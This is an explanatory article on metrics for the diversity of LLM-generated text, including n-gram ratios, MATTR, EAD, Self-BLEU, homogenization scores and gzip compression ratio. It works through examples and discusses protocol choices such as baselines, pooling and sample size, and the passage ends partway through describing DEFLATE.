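# Measuring diversity in LLM-generated text: compression ratio, n-gram diversity and embedding-based dispersion scores

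## What is being measured, and on which texts

A diversity score measures how much the texts in a set differ from one another. Researchers compute such scores mostly on the output of large language models (LLMs), because these models tend to reuse phrases, sentence patterns and ideas from one answer to the next. Some scores count repeated runs of words or measure how far a compression program can shrink the text. Others compare only the grammar, or represent each text as a point in space and measure how far apart the points are. Different scores often give conflicting results, and even a single score can rank two models in opposite order depending on how the texts were collected.

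Suppose a model, asked for opening lines of stories, produces these:

- the quiet town held a secret
- the quiet forest held a secret
- the quiet harbour held a secret

No line repeats a word, but the three lines together contain eighteen words, of which only eight are different. This repetition is *across* the texts, so a reader who sees only one line can't notice it. Repetition *within* a text is a different fault, in which a model gets stuck and keeps repeating the same clause in one answer. Some scores, including n-gram diversity and the compression ratio, are computed on all the texts joined into one long string, so they combine the two faults. A few stuck answers can then move the score in the same direction as many near-copies would. Telling the two faults apart requires scoring each text separately as well.

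### Words, grammar and meaning

The three lines resemble each other in their words, in their grammar and in what they mean, and different tools pick up each resemblance.

To compare words, a program first splits the text into tokens. In word-based scores a token is usually a word, whereas language models work with smaller units, often fragments of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The three lines share the 3-gram "held a secret" but no 4-gram, because any four consecutive words in a six-word line include the third word, which differs between the lines. A score based only on 4-grams would therefore show no repetition.

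A part-of-speech (POS) tag is a label for a word's grammatical role. Replace each word by its tag and all three lines turn into determiner, adjective, noun, past-tense verb, determiner, noun. (So does "the angry bishop bought a tractor", which has nothing to do with quiet places.)

Differences in meaning are usually measured with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained encoder assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get nearby points. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. In two dimensions, the points (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, so their distance is 0.4. Many papers report the cosine itself, called cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.8 is a distance of 0.2.

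Researchers distinguish between lexical, syntactic and semantic diversity. Chaudhary (2025), in *Evals for Diversity in Synthetic Data*, illustrates the difference between lexical and semantic diversity with "Play the music" and "Start a song". The two phrases have no words in common, so they are completely diverse by a lexical score, even though both are requests for the same thing.

Measures at different levels can also disagree on real output. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the open model Olmo 3 from its base version, which has only learned to predict text, through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and answer well. On story prompts, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one of the post-trained versions, while the mean cosine distance between stories fell from 0.54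 to 0.20. Some of the rise in the wording score may only mean that the base model repeats itself more within a story, which a count over the whole set can't distinguish from repetition across stories. Even so, reporting only the wording score would have suggested a large gain in diversity. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues from such cases that diversity has meaning only relative to a context, which therefore has to be stated.

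### Why people measure it

One reason to measure diversity is to detect template-like answers. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that people easily notice such answers but have trouble seeing the pattern across a large collection.

Diversity is also measured in synthetic training data. Developers who lack examples often prompt an LLM with a few samples, hundreds or thousands of times. If the results are near-copies, a developer may pay for a thousand examples and get only about fifty distinct ones.

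Post-training also reduces variety. In the Olmo 3 experiments, the mean cosine distance between answers to the same prompt, averaged over tasks, fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in the two fully post-trained versions. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a substantial drop of the same kind for stories that begin "Once upon a time", which persisted when the prompts asked for several stories at once.

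A high diversity score is not good in itself. Dhingra (2026) points out in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that a question such as "What is the capital of France?" has one right answer, so variety in the answers means some are wrong. A low score is a defect only when the task allows many good answers.

### A protocol from start to finish

Before computing anything, someone has to decide which texts go in. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, offer a usefully complete example. They wanted to teach a language model the contents of a small set of documents, and did it by having an LLM rewrite each document many times and then training on the rewritings. Their method, SPA (Scaling Prompt-engineered Augmentation), uses seven fixed prompts: one asks for a mind map, another for a case study, another for a discussion between two readers, and so on. A rival method called SEAL trains the rewriting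 model by reinforcement learning. On questions about Wikipedia passages SEAL led at small scale and then levelled off, ending at 74.2% correct against SPA's 91.3%. Its rewritings looked alike to the researchers, so they measured:

1. Draw five source articles per benchmark, with a fixed random seed.
2. Discard rewritings of fewer than 100 words and cut the rest to exactly 100.
3. Collect 105 rewritings of each article from every method (for SPA, 15 from each of the seven prompts).
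4. Compute the scores on each article's rewritings separately.
5. Average each score over the five articles.

On the Wikipedia passages, the compression ratio was 19.2 for SEAL and 4.4 for SPA, where a higher ratio means more repetition. (The paper's appendix describes the direction of this score backwards, but its tables are correct.) The two figures are comparable because they were computed on equal numbers of texts of equal length. Each text is cut to 100 words because length distorts most diversity scores, but the cut also hides any repetition after the hundredth word and any method's tendency to write very short texts.

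### One prompt or many

A set can contain many outputs for one prompt or one output for each of many prompts. The first design measures whether a model gives more than one answer to the same request. The second measures whether it responds differently to different requests, and is the design that reveals stock phrases.

The three example lines could have come from one prompt or from three. If they are three answers to "write an opening line", the model varied the place slightly on its own. If the prompts were "write an opening line about a town", "about a forest" and "about a harbour", the only word that varies came from the prompts, and the model repeated the same wording around it. The texts and the score are the same in both cases, but the second is a much worse finding about the model.

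Two models can swap places in a diversity ranking depending on whether the comparison is between samples for one input or between answers to different inputs. *ORPO* (2024) introduced a way of training models on human preferences and compared it with an older one, DPO, by drawing eight samples per input. With the small model Phi-2, the ORPO version's answers were more similar than the DPO version's for a single input, but less similar across inputs. The paper interprets this as a sign that the ORPO model answers each instruction more specifically. That seems plausible, because a model with one fixed, well-fitted answer per request scores low on diversity within an input and high on diversity across inputs.

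The choice of texts also determines which scores can be compared. Shaib and colleagues had six models each write one summary of each of 500 news articles, and found compression ratios between about 2.4 and 2.7. SPA's ratio of 4.4 indicates far more repetition, but it was measured on 105 rewritings of a single article, which necessarily share names, facts and vocabulary. Comparing these ratios therefore doesn't show which model writes more varied prose.

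### Averaging or pooling

With several prompts and several outputs per prompt, one can either score each prompt's outputs and average the results, or pool all the outputs and score them together. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) scored each prompt's outputs separately. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and found that the mean similarity within each group of 50 exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

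Pooling all the responses would have hidden that result. One model's 5,000 responses form about 12.5 million pairs, and only 122,500 of them, just under 1%, are pairs of answers to the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined the study, put the typical similarity between answers to different requests at about 0.11. If the same-request pairs average 0.8 and the rest average 0.11, the pooled mean is 0.117. If the model became far more varied and the same-request average fell to 0.5, the pooled mean would fall only to 0.114, because nearly all of it reflects the variety of the prompts.

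Pooling across models raises the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 50 metaphors on each of twelve topics from each of fifteen models, and reported variety within a model, between the models' average positions, and in the whole pool. After they told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, effective rank (an embedding measure of roughly how many independent directions the responses spread in) rose by 66% within models, 26% between them, and 175% in the pool. All three figures are correct, but the 66% is the one that applies to a user who talks to one model.

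A mean over prompts can hide a few prompts on which the model always gives the same answer. Jiang and colleagues partly avoid this by reporting how many prompts fall into each range of similarity.

### How many outputs

A sum over texts grows with the number of texts, even when the texts are no more diverse. A set of n texts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If every pair lies at a distance of 0.2, the sum of distances is 0.6 for three texts, 9 for ten texts and 990 for a hundred, while the mean is always 0.2. Sums should therefore only be used to compare sets of equal size. This matters in practice because some authors use the name remote-clique for both the sum and the mean.

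Dividing by the number of texts doesn't always remove the effect of set size. For each text, the self-repetition score counts how many *other* texts contain each of its 4-grams, adds these counts and takes the logarithm. It then averages the results over all texts. If the set doubles in size and the model's habits stay the same, each text has about twice as many others to match, so the average rises by roughly log 2, or 0.69.

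Ratios also change as text is added, even if the model keeps doing the same thing. In the example lines, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words is 6/6 (1.00) for the first line, 7/12 (0.58) for the first two and 8/18 (0.44) for the first three. Ten such lines about ten places would give 15/60 (0.25).

Other scores move the opposite way. The Vendi Score estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set, and *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) shows that it was still rising at 20,000 items, the largest sample the experiment could handle. It rises because small samples miss rare kinds of items, which is true of text as well as the images tested there. MAUVE, which scores how closely a set of generated texts matches a set of reference texts, comes out too high on small samples. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports that on one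 corpus of web text the ranking of systems also changed between 128 and 1,024 texts (rank correlation 0.81), while on a less varied corpus it stayed almost the same.

A comparison should use the same number of outputs from every system, with a random subset drawn from any system that has more. A pilot can show how large that number should be. *GENIE* (2026), which proposes a measure of novelty, compared 100 pilot documents with a larger population, recorded how much the similarity scores varied, and calculated the sample needed for 98% confidence and a margin of error of 0.1. The largest sample any feature needed was 50 documents. The textbook formula is n = (zσ/e)², where σ is the standard deviation, e is the margin of error and z is a constant set by the confidence level (2.33 for 98%). With the same confidence level and margin, a standard deviation of 0.3 gives n = 49.

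### What to compare with

A compression ratio of 2.4 means little unless it is compared with the ratio of another text, and the right text to compare depends on the claim.

A claim that a model is more repetitive than people requires a comparison with human writing for the same task. Shaib and colleagues used reference summaries by journalists, which had a compression ratio of 2.28, against 2.36 for GPT-4's summaries of nearly the same length. Without the journalists' summaries, nobody could tell whether 2.36 was high or low for the task. Human text collected from the web can contain HTML and layout remnants that repeat from page to page and make the writers look more repetitive than they were.

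A claim that a model has lost diversity requires a comparison with an earlier stage, either the base model, as in the Olmo 3 work, or the training data. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares against the training data, using distinct 2-grams as a share of all 2-grams. The share was 0.71 in the training data of an OLMo model. The model's text scored 0.32 when it always chose the most probable next token, and 0.57 when it sampled from its full range of probabilities. The sampling setting alone changed the score by 0.25, more than the 0.14 gap between full sampling and the training data. Comparing two models run at different settings is therefore unfair, and a report that omits the settings is hard to use.

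The dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* is largely about which texts to use for comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarities of 0.8 and more with those of randomly paired responses, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They note that the random pairs only indicate the scale and are not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. So a good part of what looked like convergence comes from answering the same question in the same format. Some convergence remains, since in the original study's figures for one sampling method, same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did.

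Neither group measured human answers to these prompts, so we don't know whether people would do better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid online workers but dropped it because they suspected that an LLM had written most of the submissions. Anyone who wants a human baseline now has to check that people wrote the text.

### What to remove first

Adding "Sure, here is one:" to the start of each example line lowers the share of different words from 8 in 18 (0.44) to 12 in 30 (0.40), and lines that had no 4-gram in common now share three. The greeting should stay if the aim is to measure whether a chatbot sounds canned, because it is part of the evidence. It is noise if the aim is to measure whether the model produces more than one idea, and so are headings, bullet marks and closing offers of further help. This noise has to be removed before the texts are cut to a fixed length,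 or the greeting will take up part of the hundred words.

Reasoning models also require a choice about which text to measure, because they write out their reasoning before the final answer. Karouzos and colleagues removed this reasoning, so their scores cover only the answers. They also measured how much of the fall in diversity after post-training remained when they kept only correct outputs. It was 83% on an instruction-following test but under 10% on a set of programming problems, where nearly all the lost diversity had therefore come from incorrect outputs.

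Some outputs contain several answers. Of the 750 responses in Schaeffer and colleagues' collection of metaphors about time, 132 were menus offering a choice of metaphors. The effective number of different comparisons for time was 6.2 across all responses, but 1.9 among those that committed to a single metaphor. Dhingra distinguishes variety within a response from variety across responses, and notes that current models favour the first. A menu may suit a user who wants options, but the 1.9 figure better describes the variety found by someone who asks a thousand times and keeps one line from each reply.

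### Drawing the sample again

A score from one random draw carries sampling error, and Shaib and colleagues warn that draws from the same source may differ enough in diversity to mislead. Repeating the draw and reporting the spread addresses this problem. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* uses ten independent sample sets with confidence intervals, and *Hacking Generative Perplexity* averages over five random subsets.

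Whether to redraw outputs or prompts depends on the claim. New outputs to the same prompts show how stable the score is for those prompts. Only new prompts show whether the result holds beyond them, and prompts differ a great deal. Among Schaeffer and colleagues' twelve topics, time had the least variety within models, and it is also the most prominent example in *Artificial Hivemind*. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compute their error bars across topics. A common mistake is to treat pairs of responses as independent observations. Fifty responses give 1,225 pairs but only fifty independent draws, so an interval based on 1,225 will be much too narrow.

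The SPA tables give averages over five articles with no measure of spread. The gap between SEAL's 19.2 and SPA's 4.4 is large enough that this hardly matters. A third method, Active Reading, scored slightly better than SPA on the same passages (4.2 against 4.4) and slightly worse on another of the paper's benchmarks (4.5 against 4.3). With so few articles and no intervals, it is unclear whether either difference would hold for another sample.

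## Counting repeated word sequences

The simplest way to score the diversity of texts is the type-token ratio (TTR), which divides the number of different words ("types") by the total number of words ("tokens"). Covington (2008), in *Text Statistics*, gives the example "A rose is a rose", which has three types in five tokens and a ratio of 0.6. The three lines about the town, the forest and the harbour have eight types in eighteen tokens, or 0.44. A higher ratio means more diversity, and a ratio of 1 means that no word occurs twice.

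*Details of Lexical Richness Measures*, the documentation for the LexicalRichness software package, credits the ratio to Chotlos in 1944 and Templin in 1957. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) reports that psychologists applied it to the speech of children with communication disorders and found that it fell the more a child said. Every further word adds one to the tokens, but it adds to the types only if it hasn't occurred before. New words soon become less frequent, because a speaker keeps needing "the", "is" and the name of the topic. A text of 2,000 words therefore has less than twice the vocabulary of a text of 1,000 words.

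### A moving window

Covington and his colleague Joe McFall got round this problem by measuring stretches of equal length. Their moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) takes words 1 to 100, then 2 to 101, then 3 to 102, and so on, and averages the ratios. For a text of N tokens and a window of w tokens,

MATTR = ΣVᵢ / (w(N − w + 1)),

where Vᵢ is the number of types in the i-th window. Higher again means more diverse. Covington (2007), in *MATTR User Manual*, suggests a window of 100 words or fewer for detecting repetition, and a longer one for estimating the size of a writer's vocabulary.

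Repeated words don't affect the score if they are at least a full window apart. If the three example lines are joined into one string and the window is six words, the MATTR is 1.00, because each repeated word comes back six places later and every window contains six different words. With a window of twelve, it drops to 7/12, or 0.58. Similarly, with a 50-word window, a thousand identical 300-word chatbot answers joined end to end would score about the same as a single copy. MATTR is therefore a reasonable measure of repetition within an answer but a poor way to find stock answers.

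In *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, Bestgen (2025) identifies another weakness. Words near the ends of a text count for less because they fall into fewer windows. His smallest example is the five-token text "a r r r r", with a window of three. The windows contain 2, 1 and 1 types, so the score is 4/9, or 0.44. Moving the "a" to the middle raises the score to 0.67, though the words are the same. In an artificial text of 200 tokens, he could move the score between 0.10 and 0.34 by reordering the words. Bestgen prefers an index called HD-D, the average type-token ratio over all possible samples of w tokens from the text, regardless of their position. For the five-token text, HD-D is 0.53 in any order. The ends hardly matter in a long string of joined answers, so his objection applies mainly when someone scores short texts one at a time.

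### From single words to phrases

A model can use a wide vocabulary and still repeat whole phrases. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) studied early chat models that answered almost anything with "I don't know". In one model trained on film subtitles, four stock replies made up 32% of the output. The paper introduced two scores to measure the problem. Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of generated words, and distinct-2 is the number of different 2-grams divided by the same total. Later authors generalised this to Distinct-n, and usually divide by the number of n-grams instead, as *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) does. The example lines have nine different 2-grams, so their distinct-2 is 9/18 = 0.50 by the original definition and 9/15 = 0.60 by the later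 one.

N-gram diversity adds up these ratios for n = 1 to 4:

n-gram diversity = Σ (unique n-grams / all n-grams), for n = 1, 2, 3, 4.

"Unique" here means different, so an n-gram that occurs three times counts once. The maximum is 4, and higher means more diverse. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* attributes the score to several papers from 2023, among them Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*

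The example lines show how the calculation works. Inside the lines there are fifteen 2-grams, five per line. Three of them ("the quiet", "held a", "a secret") occur in every line, and each line has two of its own, such as "quiet town" and "town held", which makes 3 + 6 = 9 different ones. The other rows follow in the same way:

| n | Counted inside each line | Counted on the joined text |
|---|---|---|
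| 1 | 8/18 = 0.44 | 8/18 = 0.44 |
| 2 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 10/17 = 0.59 |
| 3 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| 4 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 13/15 = 0.87 |
| Sum | 2.88 | 2.65 |

The columns differ because joining the lines creates n-grams that aren't in any single line, such as "secret the", which spans the end of one line and the start of the next. It occurs twice, so it adds two to the total but only one to the unique count. The formula in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* uses the joined text. The effect is large with six-word lines, where six of the fifteen 4-grams cross a boundary. With 500 summaries of 50 words each, about 6% would. Either method is defensible, but scores from one aren't comparable with scores from the other.

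Counting 4-grams only within each line gives a ratio of 1.00, even though the lines are nearly identical, because every 4-gram includes the one word that changes. The fixed wording in a longer text would also produce no repeated 4-grams if at least one word in every four consecutive words varied.

In real collections most of the differences lie in the middle of the range of n. Padmakumar and He hired 38 writers to produce essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. They collected 100 essays for each condition and computed the share of unique n-grams. Subtracting each share from 100% gives the n-grams that merely repeat an earlier one:

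| Repeated n-grams | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 88.1% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| n = 2 | 39.8% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| n = 3 | 10.2% | 11.4% | 13.1% |
| n = 4 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| n = 5 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

The first four rows correspond to an n-gram diversity of 2.59 for people writing alone and 2.52 with InstructGPT. This drop is small, but the share of repeated 5-grams rose by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.9% to 2.3%. The sum doesn't reflect this increase because it stops at n = 4, and because even a large relative increase in repetition barely changes a ratio close to 1. Reporting each n separately avoids the problem and takes one line in a table.

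### Correcting for the amount of text

Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, for the same reason as the type-token ratio. Li and colleagues divided by the number of words to avoid favouring long answers, but this favoured short ones. Liu and colleagues proposed dividing instead by the number of different words expected in a random text of the same length, and called the result expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD).

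To get this expected number, imagine drawing C words at random from a vocabulary of V words that are all equally likely.

1. A single draw misses a given word with probability (V − 1)/V.
2. All C draws miss it with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C.
3. The word therefore turns up at least once with probability 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C.
4. Adding this probability over all V words gives the expected number of different words, V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C].

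If N is the number of different words actually observed, then

EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

A die can serve as a check, with V = 6. Six rolls show 3.99 different faces on average, and twelve rolls show 5.33, so the ratio of different faces to rolls drops from 0.67 to 0.44 even though the die is the same. Dividing the average number of different faces by the expected number gives 1 in both cases. A higher EAD means more diversity, and a text that scores 1 has as many different words as the same number of words drawn at random from the dictionary.

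Words are not equally likely. "The" is far more common than "harbour", and a word's probability also depends on its neighbours. "And" is frequent, but Covington notes (crediting Anthony Kenny) that "and and" almost never occurs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the true expectation would require the probability that each word never appears in the texts, which is hard to compute and differs from one kind of text to another. They use the equal-probability case as an upper limit and assume that the true number grows roughly in proportion to it.

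The effect of the correction depends on the size of the collection. Liu and colleagues recommend a common V of 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT. With that value, the expected number of different words is 17.99 for 18 words, 984 for 1,000 words, about 8,530 for 10,000 and about 29,370 for 100,000. EAD is therefore almost equal to Distinct-1 up to a thousand words, although real text starts repeating words within a sentence or two. The correction becomes substantial only when the number of words approaches V. Far beyond V, the denominator stops growing while rare new words keep appearing, so EAD begins to rise with length instead.

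This fits what Liu and colleagues observed when they scored 2,000 sentences at a time, well within the range where the correction matters. As sentences got longer, EAD stayed roughly level on film subtitles and Reddit but fell on Twitter. They suspect that Twitter's length limit makes people pack more into short messages. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes EAD as a length-independent measure, which is too strong for small sets and for sources like Twitter.

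On large sets, the correction can separate systems with the same Distinct-1 score. In Liu and colleagues' test of ten dialogue systems, two scored 2.35% on Distinct-1, but their replies averaged 8.7 and 9.9 words. Their EAD scores were 4.80% and 5.23%, and human raters also found the second system more diverse. Across all ten systems, the rank correlation with the raters was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for Distinct-1 on one dataset, and 0.65 and 0.62 on another. Ten systems is a small sample, and the raters were told not to count different words, because new words are harder to add in long sentences. EAD adjusts for the same effect, so the instructions produced some of the agreement.

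Applying EAD to 2-grams, as *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* does, creates another problem. If V stays at 30,522, the denominator cannot exceed 30,522, but the number of different 2-grams in a large collection easily can. If V is instead the number of possible 2-grams, about 932 million, the correction almost disappears and the score is nearly the same as Distinct-2. Anyone who reports EAD for 2-grams should state which V they used.

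### Counting the texts that share a phrase

The self-repetition score measures repetition across answers and, unlike the scores so far, excludes phrases that recur only within one answer. Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers* (2022) after noticing that summarising models produced the same sentences for unrelated inputs. One model, trained on scientific papers and then applied to news, wrote "this paper reports the results of an investigation" in 143 of 11,490 summaries, including one about a murder suspect.

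For text i, with m n-grams of four or more words that also occur in another text, the score is

Rᵢ = log(N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₘ + 1),

where Nₖ is the number of texts that contain the k-th of these n-grams. Higher means more repetition, and 0 means none. The logarithm keeps a few extreme texts from dominating the average. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* uses a slightly different version, which takes only 4-grams and counts only the *other* texts. If three texts share a single 4-gram and nothing longer, each text scores log 4 = 1.39 by the original formula and log 3 = 1.10 by the later one.

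Salkar and colleagues also report a simpler figure for a whole collection, the share of texts with at least one such n-gram. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, it was 0.69 for people and between 0.80 and 0.96 for three models. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was 0.27 for people and about the same for the models. On scientific abstracts, it was 0.99 for both because academic writers rely on the same stock phrases, so there the figure can't distinguish the models from people. Longer texts have more chances to share a phrase, so this score is also comparable only between texts of similar length.

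### Comparing texts in pairs

Researchers also measure diversity by comparing a machine's texts with each other, using metrics originally built to compare machine text with a human reference. For each of these metrics, a higher score means less diversity.

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced Self-BLEU in *Texygen*, a platform for testing a kind of text generator that often collapsed into producing a few similar sentences. BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, calculates the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in the reference texts. It does this for each n from 1 up to a chosen limit, usually 4, and takes the geometric mean of the shares. It also lowers the score of texts that are too short (*Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation*, 2024). Self-BLEU scores each text using all the others as references, then averages the results.

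The line about the town shares five of its six words, three of its five 2-grams and one of its four 3-grams ("held a secret") with the other lines. It shares none of its three 4-grams. With a limit of 3, BLEU is the cube root of 5/6 × 3/5 × 1/4, which is 0.50. The other two lines give the same result, so Self-BLEU is 0.50. With the usual limit of 4, the product includes 0/3, so Self-BLEU is 0. Many programs avoid such zeros by smoothing. A common rule replaces the first zero count with one half, which turns 0/3 into 1/6 and gives a Self-BLEU of 0.38. The same three lines can therefore have a Self-BLEU of 0.50, 0.38 or 0, depending on the limit and the smoothing.

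Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, found no standard implementation of Self-BLEU and saw very large differences between the versions in different papers. He suspects that the original code includes each text among its own references. Since any text matches itself perfectly, that mistake would push the score towards its maximum whatever the model wrote. Implementations can also either compare a text with all the others at once, as Zhu and colleagues do, or average over separate pairs. In the first design, an n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any other text, so the score rises as the set grows.

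Padmakumar and He use the pairwise average under the name homogenization score. For a text d in a set D of texts on one topic,

hom(d) = (1 / (|D| − 1)) × Σ sim(d, d′), over all other texts d′ in D,

and the score of the collection is the mean of hom(d) over all its texts. (The formula printed in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* omits this last division by the number of texts, but the values reported there are averages.) The similarity can be any measure that compares two texts. Padmakumar and He use two of them:

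- ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Any two of the example lines share "the quiet … held a secret", five words out of six, so the similarity is 0.83.
- BERTScore gives every token an embedding that depends on its context, matches each token with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. It can therefore give credit for synonyms.

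Padmakumar and He reduced each essay to a list of its main points and compared the lists using ROUGE-L. The score was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The InstructGPT score was significantly higher than both others in a t-test. But each essay also enters the scores of the others on its topic, so the scores aren't independent and the t-test probably overstates the certainty of the result.

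The three example lines show how far apart these scores can be on the same text:

| Score | Higher means | Value for the three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio (Distinct-1) | more diverse | 0.44 |
| MATTR, window of 6 or 12 words | more diverse | 1.00 or 0.58 |
| Distinct-2, divided by words or by 2-grams | more diverse | 0.50 or 0.60 |
| n-gram diversity, inside lines or joined | more diverse | 2.88 or 2.65 (maximum 4) |
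| EAD, V = 30,522 | more diverse | 0.44 |
| Self-repetition | less diverse | 0 |
| Self-BLEU, up to 3-grams or 4-grams, unsmoothed | less diverse | 0.50 or 0 |
| ROUGE-L homogenization | less diverse | 0.83 |

Self-repetition, MATTR with the short window, and Self-BLEU with 4-grams all give these near-copies the best possible score. ROUGE-L comes closest to a reader's impression because it can skip the one word that changes and match the words on both sides.

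### Settings that change the result

Punctuation can change the scores if the program treats it as a separate token. Adding a full stop to the end of each example line then gives all three lines a shared 4-gram, "held a secret" plus the full stop. N-gram diversity within the lines falls from 2.88 to 2.55, and the share of texts with a repeated 4-gram rises from 0 to 1. If the program splits only at spaces, "secret." remains one token and the scores stay the same.

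If "A" and "a" count as different words, "A rose is a rose" has four types instead of three, and the ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The usual remedy is to lowercase the text first, although this merges a few words that are really distinct, such as "May" and "may".

Diversity ratios depend on what counts as a word. *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, an earlier paper by Bestgen, lists spelling forms, dictionary forms and whole word families as possible definitions of a type. Counting "walk" and "walked" as one type lowers every ratio. Language-model tokenisers instead split rarer words into fragments, so a 4-gram of fragments may span only two or three words.

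The length of the n-gram can change which system scores as more repetitive. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the generator SeqGAN had a higher Self-BLEU than TextGAN with n-grams up to length 2 (0.950 against 0.942), but a lower one with n-grams up to length 3 (0.840 against 0.931).

A published score is therefore hard to reuse unless the paper lists the software, its version and these settings. Recomputing the score on both sets of texts with one program is safer than comparing a new score with a published one.

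### Paraphrases and common words

A word-based score counts any paraphrase as diversity, such as "Play the music" and "Start a song". When Li and colleagues added a method that favours varied wording, they got pairs like "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue", which share no 2-gram and have 6 distinct words out of 7 in total. Of the scores in this section, only BERTScore is meant to detect such similarity in meaning, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that it barely differed between human and machine text.

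The opposite error also occurs. Covington points out that "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same word frequencies. A score based on single words therefore treats the second sentence as pure repetition of the first, while one based on 2-grams shows no overlap.

For n = 1, the result depends largely on the most common words, such as "the", "of" and "is", which fill a large part of any English text. This is why the share of distinct words in Padmakumar and He's essays was so low even for people writing alone, and why it differed by only 0.4 percentage points between that group and the InstructGPT group. The fifty most common words had similar frequencies in all three groups, but common 5-grams recurred more often in the InstructGPT essays. The type-token ratio also doesn't distinguish between the possible causes of a low score, which Covington lists as a small vocabulary, repeated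 phrases and staying on one subject, which is often a virtue.

None of these scores measures the quality of the text. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Twitter conversations, an older translation-based system had a distinct-2 of 0.351, compared with 0.270 for their best model, but human judges preferred their model's replies.

### The cost of comparing pairs

To compute the ratios, a program reads the text once and keeps a table of the n-grams it has found, so twice as much text takes about twice as long. MATTR is nearly as fast, because moving the window by one word changes only the word that enters and the word that leaves. Self-repetition measures overlap between texts, but it can be computed without comparing every pair, because a table of how many texts contain each 4-gram is enough.

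Scores that compare every text with every other soon become slow as a set grows, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. A set of 500 texts has 124,750 pairs, and a set of 50,000 has about 1.25 billion. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimated that Self-BLEU and the homogenization scores would take between 48 and 800 hours on roughly 50,000 training instructions, and left them out.

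A random sample solves most of this problem. A thousand texts have 499,500 pairs, which would take about 20 minutes at the slowest of those estimated speeds. The average over a random sample of pairs is also a fair estimate of the average over all pairs. This doesn't hold for the original form of Self-BLEU, because its score depends on the number of references, so every system needs a sample of the same size. Padmakumar and He reduced the work by comparing only essays on the same topic. With ten essays on each of ten topics, this leaves 450 pairs per group instead of 4,950. It also keeps differences between topics out of the score.

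## Compressing the text with gzip

A compression program shrinks a file by storing repeated material once and pointing back to it. The more a set of texts repeats itself, the smaller its compressed file, so file size can serve as a measure of repetition. To compute the compression ratio (CR), join all the texts into one string, compress it with the program gzip, and divide:

CR = size of the original text / size of the compressed text.

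A higher CR means more repetition. A CR of 2.5 means that the compressed text takes up 40% of the original space.

Unlike n-gram scores, gzip needs no tokeniser or fixed sequence length, because it matches byte sequences of many different lengths. In plain English text, each byte is one character. gzip also goes through the text only once, so it stays fast on sets where comparing every pair of texts would take days.

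### Replacing repeats with references

gzip uses a compression method called DEFLATE, which Deutsch (1996), in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*, describes in detail. It combines two older techniques. One of them, LZ77, dates from a 1977 paper by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv and deals with the repeats. It works through the text from start to end:

1. Take the next three bytes and look up where the same three bytes occurred earlier.
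2. If they haven't occurred, write the first of them unchanged (a "literal") and move on by one byte.
3. If they have, compare the earlier passages with the upcoming text, starting with the most recent, and choose the longest match.
4. Write a reference (length, distance), which means "go back this many bytes and copy that many", and skip past the matched passage.

A reference can copy 3 to 258 bytes, so a longer repeat takes several references. A reference can reach back at most 32,768 bytes (32 KB), a limit known as the window.

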